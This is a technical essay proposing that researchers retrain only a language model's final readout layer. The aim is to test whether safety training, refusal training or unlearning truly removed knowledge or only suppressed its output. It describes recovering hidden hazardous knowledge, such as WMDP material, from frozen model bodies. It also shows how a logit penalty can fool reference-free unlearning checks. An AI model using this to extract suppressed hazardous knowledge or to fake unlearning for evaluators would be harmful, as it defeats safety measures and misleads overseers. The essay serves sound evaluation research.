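# Retraining Only the Final Readout as a Control for Claims about What Safety Training Changed

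## The final readout, the rest of the model, and claims about what training changed

Developers train language models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large body of writing. Developers then adjust it to follow instructions, decline dangerous requests, or stop answering questions on subjects they don't want it to know about. Papers about this second stage often conclude that training changed what the model knows or is disposed to do. But the researchers have usually measured the model's output, and quite different changes inside the network can produce the same change in output. One check that takes little compute is to retrain only the network's last linear layer and see how much of the reported change this can reproduce in the original model or undo in the trained one.

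An early case shows why researchers might want such a check. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two Microsoft researchers, tried to make Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter books. The model had learned the books' contents during a pretraining run of more than 184,000 GPU-hours, and they reported that about one GPU-hour of further training was enough to "effectively erase" its ability to recall them. Before this training, the model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, and afterwards it completed it with a talking cat and a dragon. The probability of "magic" as the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero within 120 training steps, while scores on ordinary benchmarks changed little (0.577 to 0.560 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion).

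For each token of the books, Eldan and Russinovich estimated what a model that had never read them would predict next, partly by swapping some 1,500 names and terms for generic ones, so that "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy". Then they trained the model toward those predictions. A network can learn to match them in at least two ways. The layers that used to work out something amounting to "Ron and Hermione" may have stopped doing so. Or they may still do it, but some late step no longer turns the result into those words. Either change could produce the answer about the talking cat.

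Further prompting doesn't settle the matter either. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, called the claim overbroad after fewer than a dozen trials, in which the model repeatedly mentioned Harry Potter. In one trial, it said that "muggle" comes from the Harry Potter series by Terry Pratchett. The model may have lost part of what it knew, or it may have kept the knowledge but been unable to output it reliably. The question is still open for newer methods. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a gap between information that looks forgotten on standard tests and information that resists recovery. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined publicly released models to test whether unlearning had hidden hazardous facts or removed them.

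### How a network arrives at its scores

An image classifier is the simpler case. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write it as

f(x) = W·φ(x) + b.

Here φ stands for all the layers except the last. It turns the pixels of an image x into the hidden state h, a vector of a few hundred numbers. W is a matrix with one row per class, and b holds one constant per class. The score for class k, called its logit, is z_k = w_k·h + b_k, the dot product of row k with h plus the constant for that class. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In ResNet-18, a common image network, with ten classes, h has 512 entries and the last layer has 5,130 parameters out of roughly 11 million.

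Language models end the same way. Nearly all of them are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model looks up a vector for each. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer an attention step lets every position draw on the positions before it, a small feed-forward network works on each position separately, and both add their results to the running vector. After the last layer and a rescaling step, the vector at the final position is h. The model multiplies it by a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary, and often there is no constant term, so that

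logits = W·h.

The softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole computation again.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, cut the language model at the same place where Gao and colleagues cut the classifier: on one side all parameters up to the final linear layer, on the other W and b. Everything that produces h is the body, and W with b is the readout. Other names for the body are backbone, encoder and feature extractor; for the readout, head, classifier, decoder, lm_head and unembedding. In Llama 2 7B the hidden state has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary 32,000 tokens, which makes a readout of 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. (Some models use one matrix both for the readout and for looking up the input vectors, which complicates retraining it alone.)

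In the Harry Potter case, the logit for "Hermione" is one row of W times h. It can drop because the body produces a different h or because the row has changed, and the logit alone doesn't show which. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case, in which deleting a classifier's output unit for one class reduces its accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

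### What the training procedures do to the weights

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from people's choices between pairs of replies. Developers fit a second network, the reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without straying far from where it began, by maximising

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the reward for reply y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is its starting version, and the KL term grows as the two models' output probabilities move apart. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model. For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, its loss is

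−log σ( β·log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β·log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

with σ the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the rejected one. Both objectives depend on the model only through the text it produces and the probabilities it gives to text. Their gradients run back through the readout into the body, so by default every weight moves a little. Developers short of memory often train only small add-on matrices inside the body's layers, a technique called LoRA, and leave the readout as it was. The usual evidence that such training worked is a preference vote. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, for instance, showed crowd workers pairs of replies to 300 test prompts in order to compare a model trained without RLHF against well-known products, some of them trained with it.

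Refusal training applies the same methods to a narrower set of prompts. Developers write replies that decline a harmful request and explain why, then train the model to predict those replies token by token, or they have the reward model rank refusals above compliance. This can take little data. Zhou and colleagues included 13 such prompts among 1,000 training examples, and the resulting model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. Larger evaluations also report percentages: how many harmful requests the model refuses, how many jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a refusal) succeed, and how many harmless requests the model wrongly refuses.

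Unlearning uses a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, on which it should perform as before. The clean solution is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone, but this is too expensive for a large model, so researchers alter the existing weights instead. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts twelve methods for language models into three families. Divergence-driven methods push the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), for example, treats the forget-set answers as rejected replies in a loss much like DPO's. Rejection-based methods train the model to decline questions about the forget set. Representation misalignment changes the hidden states themselves. Its standard example, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), shifts the hidden states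 at chosen layers on forget-set text while holding them steady on the retain set. Any change of weights that produces the right probabilities will minimise a loss on token probabilities, so such a loss doesn't require removing anything from the body. RMU at least targets the body, though scrambling a hidden state may not remove the information in it.

The standard evidence of unlearning in image classifiers is that accuracy collapses on the forget set but not on the retain set. For language models, the evidence is often the score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) gives the usual target as about 25% on WMDP, the score of random guessing among four options, with performance on the general-knowledge test MMLU close to the original model's. Reisizadeh and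 colleagues point out that to fail a multiple-choice question, a model need only lose the right ranking among a few answer tokens at a single position.

### Four claims that share the same evidence

Researchers draw at least four different conclusions from scores like these.

The most ambitious claim is that the knowledge is gone. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) describes WMDP accuracy as a measure of whether the model has "truly forgotten" sensitive knowledge. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) unlearns topics such as the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials. It uses a finer measure, the negative log-likelihood of the answers, and treats a rise in it as demonstrating "targeted knowledge removal". This measure has the same weakness as accuracy, because an answer becomes improbable if the body no longer computes it, but also if the readout gives it less weight.

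The opposite claim, that post-training added knowledge, faces the same difficulty. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that suitable post-training lets a model take in new information and use it to answer questions that require chaining several facts. A sceptic will reply that at least some of what looks new was already in the body, and that training let the model express it.

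Other claims are about disposition, meaning what a model tends to do with what it knows. Refusal is the clearest example. Loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation for it, since a network that reliably declines questions about nerve agents must in some way register that they are about nerve agents. People disagree about how deep the change goes. Training may have reshaped how the body represents a harmful request and what follows from that representation, or it may have attached a new response to a representation that pretraining had already built.

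Claims that a change is hard to reverse are more about future training than about the present state of the model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tests one such claim by putting competing unlearning methods through the same 250 million tokens of ordinary post-training and comparing WMDP accuracy before and after. Durability in such a test does not prove removal, because a fact that is still inside the network may be hard to bring back with a particular fine-tuning recipe. Even a fact that has been removed will return quickly if the new training data contain it.

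### Suppression and erasure

Reisizadeh and colleagues distinguish output suppression from erasure in the representation. Information is suppressed when the output no longer shows it but the hidden states still carry it. It is erased when the hidden states carry no more of it than those of a reference model that was never trained on the material, with both models given the same test.

Without the comparison with a reference model, the definition would set the wrong target. Suppose a classifier has to forget one kind of animal. As Bhattacharjee and colleagues explain, a model that never saw that class will still tend to separate it from the others, because it resembles classes the model does know. A method that reduced this separation to zero would therefore destroy more than retraining from scratch would.

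The test is usually a probe, a small predictor that researchers train on frozen hidden states to see what can be read from them. A freshly trained readout is a probe on the last hidden state, h. It can miss information that is present in earlier layers but not in h, which is why Bhattacharjee and colleagues report every layer. A powerful enough probe with enough labelled examples could also learn to work out the answers itself. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, note that a transformer's hidden states in principle preserve everything in the input text, so the sensible question is what is easy to read from them.

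*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) counts a capability as erased when no prompt, password or trigger can bring it back without a change to the weights. By that criterion, RMU and NPO erase capabilities, but the same models might be cases of suppression under the definition used here.

Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Some papers use the word more loosely. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, uses it for training a student on the teacher's written responses. A student with a frozen body can also be trained to match a teacher's probabilities, so a safety-trained model could be the teacher for a new readout on the original model.

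These claims are part of an older dispute about what alignment teaches a model. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with its users. Raghavendra and colleagues call this "at best, an over-simplification", because models keep improving on mathematics and reasoning tasks as the number of post-training examples grows. Part of the problem, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues observe, is that nobody had precisely defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so supporters could argue from how few examples adaptation needs, how few parameters it changes, or how well a good prompt works without any training. Retraining only the readout is a strict version of the argument from few parameters, because it fixes in advance which weights can change and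 the rest of the model computes exactly what it did before.

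## How the control is run and what each result shows

The readout-only baseline retrains the readout of the original model to test whether a new readout alone could have produced the behaviour that safety training produced. The readout recovery test retrains the readout of the safety-trained model to test whether the rest of the model still contains information that no longer appears in its outputs. The baseline is mostly the right test for claims about disposition, such as a new habit of refusing, and the recovery test is mostly the right one for claims that knowledge is gone. Both take little compute, and they can give different results for the same model, so it makes sense to run both.

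### The readout-only baseline

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests. To build the baseline, the researcher takes the model from before that training, freezes its body, and trains only W, and b if there is one, on the developer's data with the developer's loss. (If the readout shares its matrix with the input lookup, it needs its own copy first.) The researcher then gives the same test prompts to the original model, the fully trained model and the readout-only model. Some of these prompts should be on topics missing from the training data. For example, a readout trained on many refusals about explosives may have learned little more than to refuse when explosives come up, and testing it with questions about poisons will show whether this happened.

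The share of the change that the new readout reproduces is

s = (readout-only − original) / (fully trained − original).

In an invented example, the original model refuses 20% of harmful test requests, full training raises this to 95%, and training the readout alone raises it to 89%. Then s = (89 − 20)/(95 − 20) = 0.92, so training the readout alone accounts for 92% of the reported change.

A readout could reach 89% by refusing nearly everything, so the refusal rate on harmless prompts should appear next to that figure. The fairest comparison is between versions of the two trained models that refuse equally many harmless prompts. The models should also write full replies, because a readout that has learned to begin with an apology may still go on to answer the harmful request. When full training barely changed the score, the denominator of s is close to zero and s is meaningless.

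Researchers can also train the new readout by distilling the fully trained model into it. Training on the developer's data tests whether the same recipe would have worked with the body frozen, while distillation measures how close any readout can come to the trained model's outputs, whatever recipe produced them. Distillation is also easier to do well. On a fixed text, the frozen hidden states don't depend on the readout, so the researcher can compute them once and store them. The cross-entropy loss is then a convex function of W and b, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum. If a fully converged readout still can't match the trained model on the text used for distillation, no linear readout can. Reward-based training doesn't have this property, because the text that earns the reward changes as the readout changes.

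### The readout recovery test

For the recovery test, the researcher splits the lost material into training and test parts. They freeze the safety-trained body, train a new readout on the training part mixed with ordinary retain data, and score the result on the test part. They then repeat this with the original model and with a reference model that never saw the lost material.

The result depends a good deal on which data are used to train the fresh readout. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, applied eight unlearning methods to an image classifier that had to forget 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures. They froze each body, discarded its readout and trained a fresh one for 30 epochs. When the fresh readout saw only the retained classes, every model scored 0% on the forgotten ones, even the model produced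 by influence unlearning, which had scored 100% on them before its readout was replaced. A readout trained without examples of a class never learns to predict it, so a recovery test that uses only retained data will make any model appear to have forgotten the class. When Dolgova and colleagues added half of the forget set to the readout's training data, differences between the bodies appeared.

They started the new readout from random weights. Reisizadeh and colleagues, working with language models, instead start from a copy of the unlearned model's readout. They train it on part of the forget set, with the loss on answer tokens only, and use it to generate answers for a held-out part. A random start removes any answer suppression in the old readout, but in a language model it requires relearning more than a hundred million weights, including rows for tokens that rarely occur. A copy needs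 far less data but starts with any suppression that was in the old readout.

The share of the lost material that the body retains is

r = (unlearned − reference) / (original − reference),

where all three scores come after the same readout retraining. With invented numbers again, suppose the original model then answers 92% of the test questions, the unlearned model 80% and the reference 60%. So r = (80 − 60)/(92 − 60) = 0.63. Simply dividing 80 by 92 gives 0.87, which counts in the unlearned model's favour 60 points that a model without the knowledge also gets. An unlearned model that had truly lost everything would score 60 in this example, and the simple ratio would still be 0.65.

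Deeb and Roger (2024) use the simple ratio in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, though they retrain the whole model rather than just the readout. They define a "recovery rate" as the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, they found rates above 88%, high enough that subtracting a baseline wouldn't change the conclusion much. Subtracting it matters more when the rate is low. On multiple-choice questions about randomly generated birthdays, two unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, while a model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining. If the original model got nearly all of these questions right, a rate of 35% corresponds to an r close to zero, and what looks like a third of the knowledge surviving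 is mostly guessing.

Refusal training has no forget set, so r doesn't apply directly. The nearest equivalent is to train a new readout to answer some harmful requests, then score how correct its answers are on other topics. The reference for that score is a model that never learned those topics, which will rarely exist. Without it, the test can still show that a new readout restores compliance, but not how much of the content was already in the model.

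### Teaching the answer instead of revealing it

Any method that trains on the lost material might teach it to the model again. If the new readout trains on a sentence about when the World Health Organization was founded and the test includes a question about that date, a correct answer doesn't show whether the body still held the fact.

Deeb and Roger's solution is to take facts that don't help anyone guess each other, split them at random, retrain on one part and test on the other. Knowing a hundred other dates, for example, doesn't help a person tell whether the WHO dates from 1948 or 1949. Unlearning was applied to both parts, so retraining on one may undo a general habit of withholding these facts, but it can't teach the model the facts in the test. Suitable data are hard to find. Deeb and Roger had to filter WMDP, the hazardous-knowledge benchmark, because some of its questions drew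 on the same information and others tested skills rather than facts. For the general-knowledge test MMLU, they sorted the subjects into ten broad categories and used different categories for training and testing. They checked that the split worked using the model that never learned the birthdays, which scored 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Using separate facts for training and testing causes a problem when only the readout is trainable. Training raises a token's logit only where that token is the correct answer. Suppose unlearning had weakened the rows of W for "Hermione" and "Hogwarts". Retraining on facts with other answers would leave those rows weak or weaken them further, so r would be low even though unlearning hadn't changed the body. The training and test answers therefore need to use the same tokens. Years work reasonably well, and so do multiple-choice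 letters, though a model can fail multiple-choice questions just by misranking a few letters. Free answers test the body more strongly if the readout starts from random weights and is trained on enough general text to relearn the whole vocabulary.

With image classes, the facts used to train the readout can't be kept separate from those used to test it. The new readout needs a row for the forgotten class, which it can learn only from pictures of that class. The researcher can hold out individual pictures but not the class itself, so the training always teaches the readout something about the class, and only a comparison with the reference model can account for this. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) trained a new linear layer on all classes, with the original labels, on top of several frozen bodies. A model retrained without the forgotten class still recognised 45.1% of its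 images. The unlearning method SCRUB scored 46.0%, only 0.9 percentage points above this reference, though its score alone would look like a serious leak. The reference can also score much higher than this. Gao and colleagues found that forgotten classes stayed linearly separable in a model trained only on retain data. When the reference comes close to the original model, there is almost no gap for r to measure, and the experiment needs different forget material or fewer training examples for the readout.

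### Working without a reference model

Nobody will pretrain a large commercial model a second time just to have a reference for it. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, studied what an evaluator can establish without a reference, using models small enough that they could build references to check the results. They used nine open models of at most 1.7 billion parameters, with five random seeds each, and taught each of the resulting 45 models four invented facts to forget and four to keep through further pretraining. Each model's reference received the same training without the facts to forget. They then produced 820 unlearned versions using several methods.

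Their test without a reference compares the facts to forget with similar invented facts that no model has ever seen. For every fact it takes

Δ = (loss under the unlearned model) − (loss under the base model),

where the loss is the negative log-probability of the answer and the base model is the one from before any of the invented facts. If Δ is clearly lower for the facts to forget than for the unseen ones, the unlearned model still knows something about them. Subtracting the base model's loss matters because some facts are easier to predict than others from the outset, and comparing both groups inside the same unlearned model keeps general damage from passing as forgetting.

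The test detected retained knowledge well, rejecting all 45 models that had retained everything and accepting 44 of the 45 references. But it needs enough unseen facts. With m facts to forget and n unseen ones, the smallest p-value a rank test can produce is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. With four of each, there are only 70 ways, so after correcting for testing up to 20 versions at once, no result could have been significant, however much a model had retained. With four facts to forget and 16 unseen ones, there are 4,845 ways, and the test rejected 498 of the 820 versions.

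Passing the test is much weaker evidence. Of the 322 versions that passed, only 28% were statistically equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts. Yang and Yeung also tried to fool the test by taking models that had retained all the facts and subtracting 10 from the logits of the answer tokens. The altered models passed the test in 28 of 45 cases. They passed the full set of output-based checks in 12, even though some of those checks did use the reference. Subtracting a constant from some logits changes only b and leaves the body as it was, so a fresh readout trained on that body would give r = 1, apart from noise. A copied readout would start with the penalty still in place, which is a reason to prefer a fresh one wherever the data allow it.

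Yang and Yeung also prove a more general limit. Two cases can look identical to an evaluator with no reference, even though the forgotten fact is arbitrary in one and can be inferred from the remaining training data in the other. A properly retrained model would assign the fact a low probability in the first case and a fairly high one in the second. Any rule that uses only what the evaluator can see must give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. This happened on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. The retrained reference had a loss of roughly 0.5 to 2 nats (a nat is a unit of log-probability) on the forgotten answers, because it had learned from the remaining authors what such answers tend to look like. On entirely new questions, the loss was about 8 nats. The test therefore rejected every unlearned version, because none could reach a level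 that the reference itself doesn't reach.

A researcher running a recovery test without a reference could use this design by training one new readout and comparing its answers on forgotten facts with its answers on matched facts that the model never saw. For arbitrary details such as dates and serial numbers, a clear gap would be good evidence of retained knowledge, but finding no gap wouldn't prove that the knowledge is gone. For anything a model could infer from the rest of its training, including much of chemistry and biology, I expect the comparison to mislead in the same way as on TOFU.

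### Budgets and seeds

All the models in a comparison need to be retrained on the same examples, for the same number of passes, with the same search over learning rates. Yang and Yeung took models that already knew the invented facts, trained them on those facts again, and measured how far their outputs on other text drifted. The drift grew with the number of steps in all five model families, so part of the change in an unlearned model during retraining happens in every model. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates over six epochs and kept the best result, which is sensible for a simulated attack. But picking the best of many runs raises any model's score, so the original and the reference need the same search.

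For s, it is less obvious what "matched" should mean, since a readout usually needs a larger learning rate than a whole network. It seems reasonable to keep the data and the number of passes equal and tune the learning rate separately for each. For r, testing one number of examples isn't really enough, because with plenty of examples the reference catches up with the original model, and with very few none of the readouts learns anything. A curve of all three scores against the number of examples is more useful than any single value. A body that needs 50 examples where the reference needs 5,000 clearly still holds information useful for the task.

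Most published unlearning results start from a single trained model and repeat only the unlearning step. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, tested how far this can be trusted by training 75 image classifiers for each task and unlearning from each of them ten times. With I trained models and J unlearning runs from each, the variance of the average score is

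(1/I) · (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn / J).

More unlearning runs shrink only the second term. For UNSIR, one of the methods Lanyon and colleagues tested, the variance in accuracy on the forgotten class averaged 38.6 squared percentage points from training and 22.9 from unlearning. Averaging ten unlearning runs from one trained model therefore leaves a standard deviation of about 6.4 points, while averaging one run from each of ten trained models leaves about 2.5. Retraining the readout also adds variation, but it takes the least compute to repeat. Lanyon and colleagues note that using several training seeds is practical even for language models when the material is added after pretraining, since teaching the TOFU facts to a one-billion-parameter Llama took them about ten minutes.

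The reference varies too. When Yang and Yeung rebuilt it from scratch, the 90th-percentile difference between versions in the loss on individual facts was about 0.9 nats in the typical model family and 2.9 in the noisiest. Only one of their 45 references met all the fixed criteria they had set for a good unlearned model. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that the result of unlearning depends on the path a model's earlier training took, at every learning rate tried, so even two originals with the same knowledge may not unlearn alike. In the invented example, moving the reference's score from 60 to 57 or 63 changes r from 0.63 to 0.66 or 0.59. That change is tolerable, but the same three points would change r far more if the reference were at 85.

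### Reading the two numbers

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| s near 1 | A new readout on the original body is enough to produce the reported scores | Whether the actual training changed the body as well |
| s near 0 | The scores need more than a new readout, if its training converged | Whether the body gained something or only rearranged what it had |
| r near 1 | The body still carries the material in a form a new readout can use | Whether anyone without access to the weights could get it out |
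| r near 0 | A new readout gets no more from this body than from the reference | Whether earlier layers or a stronger method would yield more |
| r below 0 | The body does worse than one that never saw the material | Whether the material is gone or the damage hides it |
| Reference close to original | Nothing about the unlearned body | Everything; the test needs other material or fewer examples |

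The safety-trained body affects s only through the model's output scores, so two models with the same scores will have the same s even if their bodies are very different. A high s is therefore not evidence that safety training left the body unchanged.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this would matter. Luo and colleagues pretrained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then continued training on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but their hidden states still represented a deleted expression as equivalent to the permitted ones with the same meaning. This equivalence broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps. The same happened in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. It stopped writing French well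 before step 100, and its hidden states began to lose French after that. When Luo and colleagues reintroduced French early, the model recovered it at once, but when they reintroduced it later, the model relearned it much less readily. A readout-only baseline would give practically the same s at both stages, because the original body and the final outputs are the same. I expect r to be high early and to fall later. So r applies to only one checkpoint, and a developer who continues training after the test needs to run it again.

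A low s means that a linear readout of the original model's last hidden state couldn't separate the cases that the new behaviour separates, so the reported scores required a change in the body. This result doesn't show that the model learned anything new, because a middle layer may already have represented the distinction and training may only have carried it forward to the last hidden state.

A low r has several possible explanations besides erasure. Deeb and Roger warn that if a method hides each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts won't bring back the others. The body may also be damaged. When Dolgova and colleagues trained fresh readouts to classify flowers, a task unrelated to the forgotten classes, the body retrained without those classes reached 90.3%, while the body unlearned with random labels reached only 75.5%. A method that does this much general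 damage will also lower the score on the forget set, so the new readout's performance on retained and unrelated tasks has to be reported alongside r.

Comparing s and r can reveal more than reading either alone. If s is high and r is low, a new readout would have been enough to produce the scores, but training changed the body anyway, so a developer who claimed only to have changed the outputs would be understating the method's effect. If s is low and r is high, training had to change the body to get the new behaviour but left the old material in it, which is roughly what one would expect if a model learned to recognise a forbidden subject more sharply.

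### Earlier arguments for cheap baselines

Earlier work also supports trying a simple method first. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple instructions and filters, which leave the model's weights unchanged, do surprisingly well on unlearning benchmarks. On TOFU, a filter that searched for the forgotten authors' names blocked 92% to 100% of the questions about them and none of the others. Thaker and colleagues also froze Llama 2 7B and trained a small linear classifier on top of it to choose which answers to block. It classified 97% to 99% of the forget questions and 93% to 99% of the retained ones correctly. This resembles the readout-only baseline, but the classifier only controls whether an answer is let through, while a new readout has to produce every token of the reply.

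We can calculate s from their WMDP results by using the filter in place of the new readout. On biology questions, the base model scored 63.7%. RMU (the method that scrambles hidden states) lowered the score to 31.2%, and a filter made from two yes-or-no questions to Llama 2 lowered it to 47.5%, so the filter reproduced half of RMU's effect. On cybersecurity questions, it reproduced 42%. On chemistry questions, RMU had no effect, so s is undefined, though the filter lowered the score by ten points. Simple baselines can also do harm that a single score doesn't measure. Telling Llama 2 to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter halved its measured familiarity with the books, but also lowered its score on the common-sense test HellaSwag from 0.577 to 0.189.

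Thaker and colleagues conclude that benchmarks need measures that can distinguish a prompt from a change to the weights. The readout control is one attempt at such a measure, and it is a stricter comparison than a filter. A defender of fine-tuning can object that a filter is a different kind of thing, added from outside the model, but that objection doesn't apply to a readout trained on the same data with the same loss. The guardrail argument has no counterpart to r, though for some purposes none is necessary. Thaker and colleagues assume that users can reach the model only through its developer's interface and aren't trying to break it. For those users, suppression is good enough, and a high r is a problem only if the weights might leak or be released, or if the developer has claimed that the knowledge is gone.

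Nobody seems to have proposed retraining the readout as a general standard for claims about safety training, though several groups use parts of it. Dolgova and colleagues compare fresh readouts on unlearned and retrained bodies, and Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, report a linear probe's accuracy on the frozen body alongside their own relearning scores. Both papers study image classes. Others have changed only the classifier of an image model, or distilled a new readout for a language model, to make a point about particular methods. Deeb and Roger come closest to recommending a general practice. They suggest that anyone who publishes an unlearning method say whether it is meant to remove information or make it harder to reach, and test it against recovery attempts if the aim is removal. However, their test retrains the whole model, and they list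 the computation this takes as a limitation.

The recovery test is largely linear probing with a reference model and a matched budget added. A probe can show that the original model already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but only the readout-only baseline can show whether a new readout using that distinction would have been enough to reach the refusal rate the developer reported. A more serious objection than the overlap with probing is that a large language model's readout has so many weights that retraining it may not count as a small change.

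## Theory and toy models of hidden but retained information

In an idealised image classifier, reversing a single row of the readout is enough to stop the classifier from predicting a class, no matter how much information about that class the body retains. The idealisation is based on a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, named neural collapse. It appears when developers keep training a classifier that already labels every training image correctly. The hidden states of all images in a class move closer together until they almost equal the class average, and the class averages spread out as evenly as possible. Measured from their common centre, the K class averages end up equally long, and any two of them have a cosine of −1/(K − 1). Row w_k of the readout ends up pointing in the same direction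 as μ_k, the average of class k, so choosing the highest score amounts to choosing the nearest class average.

### Reversing one row of the readout

Gao and colleagues work out what unlearning does to the readout of such a network. The method they analyse is gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the forgotten class while keeping the loss on the other classes low. They assume that the class averages stay where they are, so only the readout can change. They also include weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because gradient ascent would otherwise push the weights outward without limit. Setting the gradient to zero gives their Proposition 1. Up to a scale that depends on the weight decay,

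w_k = −(1 − γ)·μ_k for the forgotten class k, and

w_i = α·μ_i + β·μ_k for each retained class i,

with α, β and γ all between 0 and 1. In the proof, γ equals p + q/(K − 1), where p is the probability that the unlearned model gives to class k on images of that class and q is the probability it gives to class k on other images. If both are small, γ is close to zero and the reversal is nearly complete.

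Three classes are enough to check this by hand. Their averages are unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −0.5. Suppose the developer unlearns class 3 and the result is α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.2 (the proposition doesn't fix these values). The scores are then:

| Image and readout | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 3 image, original readout | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
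| Class 3 image, after unlearning | −0.35 | −0.35 | −0.8 |
| Class 1 image, after unlearning | 0.85 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Class 3 image, old w₃ put back | −0.35 | −0.35 | 1 |
| Class 1 image, old w₃ put back | 0.85 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

After unlearning, an image of class 3 scores lowest for its own class. Putting back the old w₃ restores the class completely, even though w₁ and w₂ keep their altered values. Setting w₃ to zero wouldn't have hidden the class, since a score of 0 is still higher than −0.35. To hide the class, unlearning has to make w₃ point away from the class average.

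The class 3 logit is −0.8 on class 3 images and 0.4 on all others, so anyone who can read all three logits can still identify images of the forgotten class by that unusually low value. Accuracy doesn't measure this because it depends only on which logit is highest.

In this setting, s and r follow from the assumptions. The body never changes, so a new readout on the original body can reproduce the whole effect (s = 1), and a new readout on the unlearned body can undo it (r = 1, provided the reference model does worse than the original).

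The proposition's corollary proves zero accuracy on the forgotten class but does not guarantee accuracy on the classes that the model should keep. With α = 0.3 instead of 0.9, an image of class 1 would score 0.25 for its own class and 0.4 for the forgotten one. Gao and colleagues' evidence that models keep their accuracy on these classes comes from experiments on image networks.

Real classifiers also satisfy the collapse assumption only approximately. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) describes signs of collapse that appear before the training error reaches zero and strengthen gradually afterwards. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that, in a ResNet-18, collapse on the CIFAR-10 training images did not carry over to the test images. If test images scatter around their class average, restoring one row should bring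 back most of them but not all.

The fit with language models is much worse. K evenly spread averages need K − 1 dimensions, but Llama 2 7B has nearly eight times as many tokens in its vocabulary as hidden-state dimensions. Text also rarely determines its next token, so a language model never reaches zero training error.

### Directions that don't affect the output

Reisizadeh and colleagues give an argument that doesn't depend on collapse. Suppose the hidden state moves a distance t along a unit vector v. The logits then change by t·Wv. If all the entries of Wv were equal, every logit would change by the same amount, and the softmax would return the same probabilities. They call v ε-insensitive if some constant λ lies within ε of every entry of Wv. For example, if there were three tokens and the entries were 2.00, 2.01 and 1.99, ε would be 0.01. Moving five units along v would raise each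 logit by about 10 but change the gap between any two of them by at most 0.1.

Now let S be the concept that the model should forget, such as the correct answer to a question. Let μ_S be the average position of the hidden state along v for a given value of S, and suppose that individual hidden states vary around it with Gaussian noise of variance τ². Reisizadeh and colleagues' Theorem 1 bounds two amounts of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

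I(S; h) ≥ ½·log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε²·Var(μ_S)

The hidden state is h, the next token is Z and the text so far is C. N is the entropy power, a measure of spread that equals the variance when μ_S is Gaussian. With a variance of 9, a noise variance of 1 and ε = 0.01, the hidden state carries at least 1.15 nats about the concept, while the bound for the output is 0.0009 nats.

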